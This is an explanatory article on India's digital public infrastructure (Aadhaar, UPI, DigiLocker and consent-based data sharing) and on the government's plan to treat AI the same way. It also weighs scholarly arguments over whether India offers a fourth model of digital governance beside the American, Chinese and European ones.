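# India's digital public infrastructure model for AI, and whether it is a fourth way to govern technology

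## What is digital public infrastructure, and what has India built?

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as a national identity scheme or a payment network, on which many public and private services can run. India has built some of the largest, and its government now offers the same approach as a way to organise artificial intelligence. Some scholars and commentators call this a fourth model of governing technology, alongside the American, Chinese and European models that the legal scholar Anu Bradford described in *Digital Empires* (2023). Others, including Bradford, doubt that it is a fourth model.

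### The term and its neighbours

The closest thing to an agreed definition of DPI dates from August 2023, when India chaired a meeting in Bengaluru of digital ministers from the G20, the forum of major economies. The G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) describes DPI as a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable (able to work with one another), that can use open standards, and that give equitable access to public or private services "at societal scale" under legal frameworks and enabling rules. An annex divides DPI into technology, governance and "community", which covers the companies and civil society groups that build on the systems.

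In *What is the DPI Approach?*, Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) give the market a larger role in the definition. They write as advocates. Massally heads digital programming at the UN Development Programme, and Matthan advises India's finance ministry on DPI. They say DPI needs a common modular design, a set of rules (some written into the software), and private firms that compete to serve users. Governments usually buy technology by stating a need and inviting bids, they argue, and end up with a single large product that only the vendor can alter. Under the alternative, which they call "protocols, not platforms", a public authority, or a body it trusts, sets the rules for how programs send requests to one another, and any firm that follows those rules can offer a service.

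DPI is easily confused with digital public goods, which are openly available software, data or content that anyone may reuse. A digital public good can be a component of DPI, but a country that downloads the code of an identity system must still enrol people, pass rules and persuade banks and ministries to rely on the system. The code used in DPI need not be open, since the G20 ministers expressly allowed for proprietary software. Access to the running system can also be restricted. *Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)* (Raghunath, 2026) cites Matthan's 2024 argument that DPI differs from digital public goods in this respect, because each country decides who may build on its DPI.

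DPI differs from a private platform in who controls the network. One company owns the network behind a closed payment app, and both payer and payee must have accounts with it, whereas on DPI a customer of one provider can reach the customers of all the others. DPI also differs from a system that the government runs alone, such as a tax portal, which has no competing providers, so citizens can use only the official website.

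India's government does not keep strictly to these distinctions. *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), a factsheet from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists as DPI the payment system, e-Office, which moves files between civil servants, and Aarogya Setu, a contact-tracing app from the pandemic. The ministers' text allows for this, because it adds that DPI is "an evolving concept" that may extend to systems without the characteristics it has just listed. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that no Indian statute determines what counts as DPI or which safeguards come with the label. So anyone who proposes to treat AI as DPI is extending a term that was already loosely defined.

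### The layers of the India Stack

The India Stack is the collective name for India's identity, payment and data-sharing systems and the application programming interfaces (APIs) that connect them. An API is a published set of rules that one piece of software follows to request something from another. Each system does one job, which outside services can use when they need it.

Aadhaar, the identity layer, gives each enrolled resident a unique number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. A bank or ration shop can check a person's identity by sending the number with a fingerprint or a one-time code to the central system, which returns a yes or a no. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a statutory body, runs the system. By March 2026 the authority had generated more than 1.44 billion numbers, according to the Press Information Bureau, and in the financial year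 2024–25 the system handled over 27 billion authentications. The first figure counts all numbers issued since enrolment began, so it is not the number of current holders.

The payment layer is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another instantly. In January 2026 it carried 21.7 billion payments worth 28.33 trillion rupees, or about 1,300 rupees each. The Press Information Bureau, in *The Digital India* (2026), puts the total for the financial year 2025–26 at 241.6 billion payments, about 660 million a day, compared with 20 million in all of 2016–17. The bureau also credits UPI with about 49% of the world's real-time payments. That share comes from a 2024 industry report, but the government was still quoting it in the present tense in June 2026.

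DigiLocker, launched in 2015, is a digital wallet for documents. The driving licences and school certificates in it come from the issuing authorities, so recipients do not have to trust photocopies. The official numbers are rough. In its March factsheet, the bureau reported 676 million users and more than 9.5 billion documents issued. In June, it reported 707 million users and more than 8.5 billion documents, also as of March.

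Much useful data does not come as a document, so India designed the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a technical and legal framework for sharing personal data with the person's recorded consent. It has gone furthest in finance. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a loan and the lender wants to see a year of her bank transactions. An account aggregator, an intermediary licensed by the central bank, shows her a request stating which data the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long. If she agrees, her consent becomes a machine-readable record, which her bank checks before releasing any data. The bank's data is encrypted on its way to the lender, so the intermediary cannot read it. She can later withdraw her consent. Massally and colleagues call this sort of design "obligations in code", and the Indian government calls building legal requirements into technical systems the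 techno-legal approach.

### One UPI payment, step by step

For example, Asha, a State Bank of India customer, might owe 500 rupees to Ravi, an HDFC Bank customer. She uses the PhonePe app and he uses Google Pay.

1. Asha scans Ravi's QR code or types his UPI address, which looks like an e-mail address and stands in for his account number. She enters the amount and her secret PIN. Her phone encrypts the PIN, so PhonePe cannot read it.
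2. PhonePe is not a bank. It passes the request through a partner bank to a central switch, which the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates.
3. The switch queries the bank behind Ravi's app to find the account to which his address belongs.
4. The switch sends a debit request to Asha's bank, which checks the PIN and the balance and takes 500 rupees from her account.
5. The switch sends a credit request to Ravi's bank. The bank adds the money and confirms, and both apps show the payment as complete. All of this normally takes seconds.
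6. Asha's bank now owes Ravi's bank 500 rupees. NPCI adds up what all the banks owe one another, and they settle the net amounts through their accounts at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, several times a day.

The shared part of UPI is the switch and the message formats that every participant must use. NPCI, a not-for-profit company owned by banks, runs the system. It decides who may join and sets technical standards and transaction limits, under the Reserve Bank's oversight. In early 2026, 691 banks were on the system. Unlike Aadhaar, UPI has no dedicated act of Parliament. Critics also object that NPCI promotes its own app on the same network.

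The apps compete with each other in a market that is open to newcomers in principle but concentrated in practice. Entrackr's *PhonePe gains market share in November* reports that in November 2025 PhonePe, which Walmart backs, handled 45.6% of UPI payments, and Google Pay, which Alphabet owns, handled 34.4%. Two apps with American owners or backers therefore carried four-fifths of the payments on India's public network. Asha could move to a smaller app tomorrow and still pay Ravi, which she couldn't do on a closed network, but few users seem to have had a reason to switch.

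### From a ration-list identity to a national brand

Nobody called these systems DPI when they began. Raghunath traces them to a 2006 government project to give unique identities to families below the poverty line. Manmohan Singh's government then invited the technologist Nandan Nilekani to chair UIDAI, and the project grew into a biometric identity for a population of about 1.2 billion. Much of the surrounding software came from volunteers at iSPIRT, a group of developers and entrepreneurs who wanted to make India a "product nation". They pledged to put the national interest above commercial ones, for instance by not becoming angel investors in companies that might gain from their policy work. In Raghunath's view, this idea of building for the nation made the systems "public" years before anyone used the word for them.

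Activists opposed Aadhaar from early on. They objected to imposing a digital identity on people with poor connectivity, and warned of surveillance and exclusion. The sharpest dispute was over food, because the state had linked Aadhaar to the subsidised grain that poor families depend on. Parliament gave the scheme a legal basis only in 2016, the year UPI started. In 2017, a Supreme Court judgment on the right to privacy set off further argument over whether Aadhaar could be compulsory.

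The government that took office in 2014 inherited the project and built its Digital India programme around it. In 2023, when India chaired the G20, the collection of systems got its current official name, digital public infrastructure. Raghunath describes this as a rebranding, from notorious beginnings to a symbol of soft power. That fits the chronology, since the main systems had been running for years by then. The name now also covers Brazil's instant payment system Pix and Kenya's M-Pesa, and it has been useful because it let officials from different countries compare systems that had developed separately.

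### What the G20 agreed

Agreement on the name was somewhat surprising, since few people had thought a consensus possible seven months before the ministers met in Bengaluru, according to *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri, 2023). National leaders took up the ministers' work in September 2023 in the G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration, which devotes two paragraphs to DPI.

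The wording is cautious. The leaders repeat that DPI is "an evolving concept" and that the public and private sectors both build and use it. They say it "can" be built on open standards and open-source software, and "can" enable services at societal scale. They welcome the ministers' framework for designing and governing such systems, which they describe as "voluntary and suggested". They also welcome India's plan for a global repository where countries can voluntarily share their experience. India had also proposed a One Future Alliance to give poorer countries technical help and money for DPI. The leaders only "take note" of this proposal, which in diplomatic language does not imply endorsement.

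The leaders' language on privacy is similarly noncommittal. They recognise that DPI which is safe, accountable and inclusive, and "respectful of human rights, personal data, privacy and intellectual property rights", can foster resilience and innovation. This describes the kind of system they approve of, but no member commits to building one and nobody is assigned to check. The ministers had been franker in August, when they warned that DPI without adequate safeguards, funding and technical help can lead to data breaches and "improper and unlimited access to personal data". In New Delhi, India won recognition for its vocabulary from governments as far apart as those of the United States and China, but none of them is bound to adopt its designs.

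### Agreements abroad, and what has come of them

Since then India has pursued DPI mostly through agreements with individual countries. By February 2026 it had signed memorandums of understanding with 24 states, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Brazil and Malaysia. Rajkotwala and Jadhav still put the number of states at 24 or more in September. Some of the memorandums date from 2023.

India's digital cooperation agreements commit the parties to little. *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (IANS, 2026) reports that, according to a minister's statement to parliament in July, they cover training, workshops, expert consultations, assessments of a country's readiness, and pilots of "proven digital solutions". The agreement with Armenia is typical. Under the terms in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves signing of an MoU between India and Armenia*,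 the two ministries exchange experience and technology for three years from June 2023, and each pays its share out of its ordinary budget. The summary mentions no system that Armenia must install. In July 2026, a month after that term was due to end, the minister reported that consultations with Armenia on the "potential adoption" of Indian systems had progressed.

Indian officials differ on the purpose of the agreements. The Press Information Bureau presents them as collaboration on design principles rather than the export of a product. *India has signed MoU / agreements with 23 countries*, from the government's e-governance agency NeGD, describes them as "primarily for replication and adoption" of India's platforms. Adoption has been limited so far. Kenya has gone furthest, with an implementation agreement and a non-disclosure agreement for DigiLocker, and work on a basic version of DigiLocker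 has begun in Cuba. Talks with Laos, Fiji, Colombia and others concern telemedicine, hospital and office software. Guyana signed a memorandum on UPI in November 2024, but according to a later answer in India's Parliament, the commercial agreement was still being negotiated. Brazil was running its own payment system, Pix, long before the list of agreements appeared.

Separately, the government counts nine foreign countries where UPI is live: the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Bhutan, Nepal, Sri Lanka, France, Mauritius, Qatar and, most recently, Cambodia. Only Sri Lanka is also among the 24. In Cambodia the link lets travellers pay by UPI, but it doesn't give the country an Indian-style payment system of its own.

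The Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP) is the clearest case of foreign governments running something derived from India's experience. Engineers at a research institute in Bangalore wrote it, separately from Aadhaar's own software, so that other states could set up identity systems under their own control. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have built national identity systems or registers on it. The official figure of more than 25 nations includes those that are only "exploring" the platform. Of the three countries, only Ethiopia has a DPI agreement with India, which suggests that free code a government can inspect and alter has spread further than the agreements have.

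India's offer to the BRICS group in August 2026 draws on that lesson. At the group's talks on information and communications technology on 20 August, India's junior communications minister, Chandra Sekhar Pemmasani, urged members to share modular, open-source frameworks to avoid prohibitive licence fees, according to IANS's *Digital public infrastructure key to sustainable development across Global South* (2026). Two days earlier, Indian officials had circulated a concept note with plans for a BRICS repository of DPI and joint pilot projects, according to IANS's *India presents DPI repository, pilot projects at BRICS ICT Track Meeting* (2026).

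## What does it mean to treat AI as digital public infrastructure?

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, presented the idea to other governments on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which he co-chaired with Emmanuel Macron. He said India had built DPI for more than 1.4 billion people at very low cost, according to the speech text on PMIndia. He called the vision behind it the foundation of India's national AI mission. His example was computing power, which the state and private companies pool and offer to start-ups and researchers at an affordable price.

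India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Modi said there that India shares its DPI with the world to empower others rather than to dominate them, and that AI must go in the same direction (PMIndia, *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

Other governments agreed to much less. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not use the term DPI, whereas the G20 leaders gave DPI two paragraphs of its own in 2023. The signatories recognise the importance of affordable access to AI resources, and they "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening that access. They also "take note" of a collection of successful AI applications that countries could copy. No signatory promises chips, money or models to any other. The United States and China endorsed the text,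 according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* reports 91 signatories.

At home, the idea covers three separate proposals:

- to share the inputs of AI, which are compute (processing power), datasets and models;
- to deliver AI services through Aadhaar, UPI, DigiLocker and Bhashini, a government language platform;
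- to build legal controls into the systems through which developers obtain data.

*Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, is the most detailed official case for sharing the inputs. The office describes it as explanatory, not as formal policy. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a committee appointed by the electronics and IT ministry completed in November 2025, cover all three proposals. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. It wants existing regulators to apply existing laws, such as those on data and consumer protection, and relies on voluntary commitments for much of the rest.

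### Sharing compute, data and models

The IndiaAI Mission is the government's programme for all three inputs. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1 billion). Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for GPU time through an online portal. In December 2025, according to Jain, the portal offered over 38,000 GPUs at under 100 rupees an hour, compared with more than 200 rupees globally. AIKosh, the mission's library for developers, held 5,722 datasets and 251 models from 54 organisations.

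Since then the library of datasets and models has grown faster than the pool of GPUs. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a mid-February explainer, lists more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models, though Modi gave only 7,500 and 270 at the summit that month. The previous August there had been 1,500 datasets. These counts don't show how good the datasets are or whether anyone trains on them. The number of GPUs stayed at about 38,000 over the same period, and the official target is 100,000. Modi promised 24,000 more within six months. In October, after that deadline had passed, an official said the latest bidding round would add 10,000, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

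The discount is large for a single user. Suppose a start-up needs 64 GPUs for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours, to adapt a speech model to Marathi. At Jain's prices, it pays at most about 46 lakh rupees (4.6 million) instead of at least 92 lakh. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) puts the subsidised rate at about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, which would lower the bill to 30 lakh. Taxpayers cover part of the difference. Business Standard reported that the lowest bids from GPU suppliers averaged about 115 rupees per GPU-hour over the first three rounds. If both figures cover similar chips, the state pays around 50 rupees per GPU-hour, or 23 lakh for this job.

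Models are shared less. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for foundation models, the large general models that others adapt to particular tasks, and the applicants keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The state receives shares in return for part of its support. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, it was set to take 1–2% of the start-up Sarvam in connection with a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. Jain wants the building blocks of AI to be digital public goods rather than proprietary assets, but taking a minority stake in a company that owns its model looks more like ordinary industrial policy.

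The Telangana Data Exchange, or TGDeX, is closer to DPI in the original sense. Jain calls it India's first state-led DPI for AI. TGDeX is federated, so government departments, universities and companies keep their own data, and the exchange gives developers a common way to find and use it. On an ordinary data portal, by contrast, a ministry uploads a file and users download it. In principle, a developer could use TGDeX to train a tool for spotting crop disease on an agriculture department's records without receiving a raw copy. Telangana aims to have 2,000 datasets ready for AI by 2030.

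### Delivering AI through systems people already use

The Guidelines argue that identity checks, data exchanges and payment systems can make AI services cheaper to offer at scale, particularly in poorer countries. In India, language is a large part of the difficulty in offering these services, and Bhashini exists to address it. According to Jain, the platform hosts more than 350 models for tasks such as speech recognition, translation and reading text aloud, in at least 17 Indian languages.

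A farmer who cannot read might phone to ask in Telugu whether she qualifies for a crop loan. Bhashini's models would turn her speech into text and translate it. Aadhaar would confirm her identity, and DigiLocker would supply her land record. An AI model would compare her details with the lender's rules, and Bhashini's voice software would read the answer to her in Telugu. If she took the loan, she could repay it through UPI.

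In this arrangement, AI is one more service that runs on the older systems, which keep their existing functions. The model that compares her details with the rules could be Indian, American or Chinese. So the proposal extends the India Stack without turning AI itself into infrastructure. It is also the easiest of the three to carry out, because the systems already exist and hundreds of millions of people use them.

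Reliability is the weak point of treating AI as digital public infrastructure. UPI either moves 500 rupees or reports a failure, but a language model can wrongly transcribe a dialect or misstate a rule and still produce a fluent answer. A common format for requests does not make the answer correct. The committee accepts that AI systems are probabilistic and recommends human review at critical decision points where appropriate.

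### Building controls into the supply of data

The Guidelines extend the techno-legal approach to AI. The committee's main example is DEPA for AI Training, an adaptation of the consent system that Indian banks and lenders use to share customers' records. Under the proposal, privacy-preserving techniques would protect personal data as it enters training, and auditors could check how a developer had used it.

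The committee acknowledges that privacy techniques can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks and that the design offers little control over a model after training. The lack of control arises because training uses data differently from lending. A lender uses one applicant's transactions to make a decision about her, while a developer uses many people's records to adjust a model, which retains what it has learned and may end up in products that nobody had thought of when those people consented. If one of them withdraws consent, the system can block further sharing, but the model stays the same unless the developer retrains it or finds a way to remove the influence of her data. For such reasons, the committee also wants audits for bias, transparency frameworks and specific rules for high-risk sectors.

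Consent also limits what data developers may take from the existing systems. Ashish Bharadwaj and Nada Shawl, in Gateway House's *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (2026), point out that data does not become available for AI just because it passes through DPI. When processing relies on consent, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires that consent to be for a specified purpose and to cover only the data necessary for it. A customer who shares her bank statements to get a loan has not agreed to let them be used to train a chatbot. Similarly, the records of India's roughly 20 billion monthly UPI payments are not automatically available for training AI. The committee lists as unresolved whether purpose limits are compatible with how modern AI works, and how far the exceptions for research and publicly available personal data extend.

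### A payment standard and a GPU-hour

Any number of banks can follow the same payment standard at once, and each bank that joins makes the network more useful to the others. But when one firm uses a GPU-hour, no other firm can use it, so someone has to decide who gets it. Someone also has to pay for it. UPI has running costs too, but an extra payment adds very little to them, whereas the cost of compute grows with every hour of use. Datasets are more like the payment standard, since many developers can copy one without using it up. Trained models can be copied in the same way, but running them requires compute.

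Compute can still count as infrastructure even though its capacity is limited, since the same is true of roads and power grids. But because of that limit, serving one more user is not as cheap as it was with India's earlier systems, and that low cost was part of what Modi advertised in Paris.

Private companies own the chips in the national pool. The winning bidders include Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data centre company Yotta. In the latest round, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from them and allocate it to applicants as requests come in, so the government decides who gets the subsidised hours. Some Indian states have begun to make such choices too. Gujarat offers shared GPUs to its departments, to institutions and to "selected" start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

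Rationing has been less of a problem so far than one might expect. ANI reported that by August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects totalling 9.3 million GPU-hours. That is about 39,000 hours each, slightly less than the start-up in the example needs, and the total would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for only ten days. This is a poor measure of how much of the pool is in use, because the total may leave out the teams that build foundation models and some of the GPUs may not be running yet. Still, it fits what a senior official told Business Standard in October, that there was "not enough uptake" in India. The government was likely to encourage the companies to sell capacity worldwide at commercial rates, so that they stay profitable until Indian demand picks up.

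Indian firms complain of the opposite. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said the same month that he was short of GPUs and faced a three-to-six-month wait, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Investors and a robotics founder described delays of three or four months. Both accounts can be true. These firms seem to want their own chips or capacity they can count on for years, while the mission offers approved applicants hours on particular machines. If so, the pool doesn't offer what these firms need, and cheaper hours alone won't fix that.

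Sahdev thinks the mission is buying the wrong thing. He cites an estimate by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank, that compute subsidies take over 40% of its budget. He argues that chips are out of date within a few years, that global competition will make compute cheaper whether or not India pays, and that India's real advantage is the variety of its languages. He is right about prices over decades, but that was little help to Indian buyers in the autumn of 2026, when one founder reported that prices for industrial-grade chips sometimes changed by a factor of two or three. The case for data is stronger, because a good collection of recordings in a neglected language can serve every developer. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports that Martin Tisné made a similar argument on a panel about public-interest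 AI, where he warned of underused "white elephant" data centres and preferred to invest in open-source software and better ways to share data.

Jain responds to the objection about scarcity that DPI for AI is a set of modular layers that many providers can share, rather than a single platform, and that it complements private investment in data centres instead of replacing it. The first layers would be directories of available resources, standard descriptions of datasets, and common rules for requesting access. Later ones could include a mechanism for coordinating compute across providers. A start-up could then send the same request to Jio or Yotta and move its job if one of them were full, much as a UPI user can change apps and still pay the same people.

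This is a good answer as far as it goes, since a request format, unlike a chip, doesn't run out. But it narrows the claim, because only the means of finding and requesting compute would be shared. The supply would still depend on budgets and on the companies that own the machines. Jain also warns that a badly designed access layer could create new bottlenecks or shut out small institutions. The exchange between compute providers is still a plan, and India currently runs a subsidy with a common application portal.

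### Chips and models from abroad

India wrote the rules of UPI and can change them at will, but it doesn't make the chips in its national pool. In the first bidding round, companies committed to supply 18,693 GPUs. According to figures in Business Standard, at least 14,376 of them, or 77%, were Nvidia's H100 and H200 models. The pool's other chips come from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, which are also American companies.

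India is still some way from making its own substitute for foreign AI chips. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects, and three had begun commercial production by August 2026, ANI reported. But the Indian-made chips that Modi announced in 2025 use 28 to 90 nanometre processes, several generations behind those used for leading AI chips.

A February 2026 agreement between the Emirati technology group G42 and the American chip company Cerebras follows the same pattern. They agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with money from the United Arab Emirates and American chips. The machine will operate under Indian rules, and its data must stay in the country. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, takes the deal as evidence that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most nations, and that they do better to manage their dependence on others. Such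 dependence is common, and she cites a think tank's finding that Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects it tracked worldwide. Rules on where data is stored give India some control over how people use the machine, but no control over the supply of future machines.

Dependence on foreign models became a public controversy in November 2026. Sarvam, the best-known company in India's effort to make AI for its own languages, has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters under the IndiaAI Mission. On 17 November, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Sarvam's co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned against relying on foreign models. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) described the anger over Sarvam selling access to Chinese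 models. The government denied any misuse of its support, and Sarvam said its commercial platform runs on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

The critics fairly asked what a subsidised company owes the public. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan agree that such a company must answer for the capabilities it was supposed to develop, but they put more of the blame on a policy that picks a few champions without building the industry around them. The Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Their developers cannot switch off a copy already running in an Indian data centre, although Sarvam's customers still depend on those developers for the next version.

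The government may go further in some fields. Earlier that month, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. That would guarantee Indian developers some customers, but their models would still run on American chips for now.

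## Is India's approach a fourth model beside the American, Chinese and European ones?

India could have its own model of governing technology even if it relies on American chips. Europe also buys most of its chips abroad, yet Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, counts the European Union (EU) as one of her three digital empires. She classifies powers by how they balance the state, the market and the individual, and by whether they extend that balance to other countries.

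She summarised the three models in a 2023 interview with Agenda Pública, *I worry that the Europeans and Americans are contributing, unintentionally*. The American model is market-driven. It prioritises free markets, free speech and incentives to innovate, and often leaves the governing to technology companies. In China's state-driven model, the government seeks technological supremacy and uses technology for censorship, surveillance and propaganda that keep the Communist Party in power. Europe's rights-driven model uses law to protect individual rights and democratic institutions, and to spread the gains from technology more fairly.

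Bradford calls these powers empires because each spreads its model abroad. American companies offer their services almost everywhere. Chinese companies build 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres and surveillance systems in other countries under a programme called the Digital Silk Road. The EU spreads its rules through its large market. Companies that want to sell there must obey EU laws, and many then apply those laws worldwide because running several versions of a product costs more. Bradford named this the Brussels Effect. The three empires often overlap in one country, where people use American apps on Chinese networks under laws copied from Europe.

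A country could therefore have a distinctive model without being an empire, if it used the model only at home or if other countries were free to borrow from it as they chose. Writers on India often fail to separate the claim that it has a distinctive model from the claim that it is an empire.

### The case for India

*Who's Rulin' Who?* (Cohen, 2024), a review of Bradford's book, makes the fullest early case for India as a fourth model. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects that the book largely leaves out a fourth, "nascent" digital empire in India. She describes India as having resisted both American and Chinese power. In 2016 its telecoms regulator rejected Facebook's Free Basics, which let people use selected apps without paying for the data. India has also repeatedly declined to join the Digital Silk Road, arguing that its projects favour Chinese firms, and has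 banned more than 300 Chinese apps, including TikTok. As part of the same policy, India has built its own DPI.

In Cohen's account, India's approach overlaps with each of Bradford's three models but fits none of them. Like Europe, India is concerned with privacy and inclusion and wants to balance privileges with responsibilities. Like China, it aims at broad development and access to finance, and its government has tools for nationalist and authoritarian control of online content. Like the United States, it is enthusiastic about home-grown enterprise and has had data leaks and fraud as private services grew rapidly. Cohen doesn't think this combination makes India's approach better than the others.

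Erik Tuchtfeld, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg, puts more weight on influence in *It’s Worth to Look Beyond the Empires* (2025). He points out that two recent European initiatives for shared digital infrastructure, the EuroStack and Germany's Deutschland-Stack, use the India Stack as a point of reference. This doesn't fit easily with Bradford's account, in which other countries copy Europe. Tuchtfeld also discusses Brazil, where a Supreme Court judge has ordered platforms to remove posts worldwide and at one point banned X, and he thinks European policymakers can learn from Brazil more easily than from China. If influence of this kind is enough to make a country an empire, there are well over four of them.

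The boldest wording comes from a 2026 article in Think Global Health, which calls India's approach a "fourth paradigm of digital governance". It bases this on public ownership of the core systems, open technical standards, state oversight of private innovation, and regulation proportionate to risk. Its main example is the strategy for AI in health care that India launched at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which proposes national testing of AI tools before hospitals adopt them on a large scale. However, "public ownership" does not quite describe UPI, because a company owned by banks runs it. The health strategy can show what India intends, but it is too new to show much about how well the approach works.

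Other reviewers of Bradford's book wanted more on India without going so far. Neha Mishra (2024), in *Review of Anu Bradford, Digital Empires*, writes that India's rise "adds another layer of complexity". She expects emerging economies to adapt digital regulation to their own circumstances, but treats these alternative models as still to come. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, finds the book "strikingly narrow" in its geography. He says a wider survey would have to include India's 2023 data protection law, an African Union convention on data security and early AI rules in Singapore. His criticism concerns the book's coverage and does not depend on there being an Indian model.

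### Is the mix India's own?

Bradford cites data law as an example of Indian borrowing. She told Agenda Pública that India's privacy law copies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in many ways, but adds rules for keeping data inside the country that are closer to China's approach. She is right about the European influence, but the resemblance to China is weaker than she suggests, because section 16 of the 2023 Act lets personal data leave India unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* adds that when Indian civil servants looked abroad for a privacy model after 2017, they turned to the US and the EU rather than China or Russia.

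But borrowing doesn't disqualify India's approach, because Bradford's own three models also borrow from one another. As Huq notes, she presents each one as a central tendency and records many exceptions. China has a strict privacy statute and built its technology industry partly with American venture capital, while Greece, Hungary and Spain have used spyware against political opponents. Bradford also says that American and European subsidies and trade restrictions have moved both powers towards China's approach. Since none of the three models is pure, India's approach can count as a fourth if it has a central idea that the others lack.

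The best candidate for a distinct fourth model is the division of labour behind UPI, in which competing private services use a shared public layer. Cohen points out that easy payments, credit for people without credit histories and digital public services are also central to China's strategy, but people there reach them largely through the apps of giant companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The American approach would normally leave the payment network itself to companies, and the EU mostly regulates how existing companies behave.

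An October 2025 essay in Phenomenal World describes the same arrangement more critically, as an alliance between the state and the software industry in which the state pays for and promotes the platforms and private firms use them to reach customers and make profits. This disagreement is about who benefits, and it doesn't make the arrangement less distinctive.

The arrangement is distinctive, but it is harder to say how specifically Indian it is. Brazil's Pix has a similar division of labour. *Why Digital Public Infrastructures* (2026), a paper from the European group Open Future, treats the Brazilian version as a local adaptation of the Indian model. Nor is India's approach always counted as the fourth. The European think tank ECDPM, in its podcast *How the India Stack could revolutionise EU tech policy*, presents it as a "Third Way" beyond America's and Europe's, leaving out China. It may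 be more accurate to speak of a DPI model, of which India is the largest and best-known example.

### Does it reach other countries?

Each of Bradford's empires gives other countries something they find hard to refuse or remove. In a speech, *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, she explained that Chinese firms build a country's basic digital networks, then maintain and update them with technology that is always compatible with more Chinese technology. Eventually it costs too much to replace everything with another supplier's technology.

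India's offer gives it no such hold, since its agreements abroad are loose and governments can run the free code without India's permission. The more faithfully India keeps its promise of open, modular systems, the less power it gains over the countries that adopt them, though an advocate of DPI might well call that the main attraction.

Europe has borrowed from India even more loosely. According to Open Future's paper, the EuroStack began as a single vision under the DPI label, then split into two, and both have dropped the label. Tuchtfeld is right that India supplied a reference point, but Europeans are free to stop using it.

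Cohen doubts that European rules spread as far as the Brussels Effect implies. If she is right, the gap between India and the EU may be smaller than Bradford thinks. A manufacturer saves money by making one version of a product, but an online service can treat users in different regions differently at little cost. Cohen writes that the largest platforms are opening their services to rivals, as the EU's Digital Markets Act requires, but only for European users. Bradford said in her speech that all the leading American technology companies use the GDPR as their global privacy policy, whereas Cohen finds that it has not meaningfully changed how they treat people outside Europe. Cohen does accept that the EU got Apple to change its charging port worldwide, and she gives no example of an Indian rule with a comparable effect.

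### Is providing infrastructure a way of governing?

Cohen's broader disagreement with Bradford helps answer the possible objection that a payment switch is a public service, like a post office, and doesn't belong in a list of ways to regulate technology. She thinks Bradford treats technology as something the law acts on, and so misses how far technology has changed the work of governing.

Cohen gives several reasons why passing laws is no longer enough. A regulator can forbid a company to use race in an automated decision, but the system may infer race from other data, along with other facts a person has chosen not to disclose. Courts cannot hear every dispute about a deleted post or a refused request for data, and a ruling on one post does not change how the company has tuned its system to favour some kinds of content. Competition law is based on a market in which buyers and sellers deal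 with each other independently, but on a platform the company's algorithms structure those dealings. Regulators have come to rely on outside auditors and on companies' own compliance procedures, which she considers often performative. She concludes that governments must develop the capacity to govern *with* digital technology, in addition to making rules about it.

On UPI, for example, a bank that ignores the common message format can't take part, so no inspector has to make it accept payments from another bank's customers. The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, requires certain large platforms to work with rival services, and officials then have to check that they do. Whoever changes UPI's format or transaction limit changes what hundreds of banks can do, and is therefore governing, even if the result looks like a technical specification. Cohen seems to mean something like this when she calls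 India's approach a model for "governing at scale via the digital transformation".

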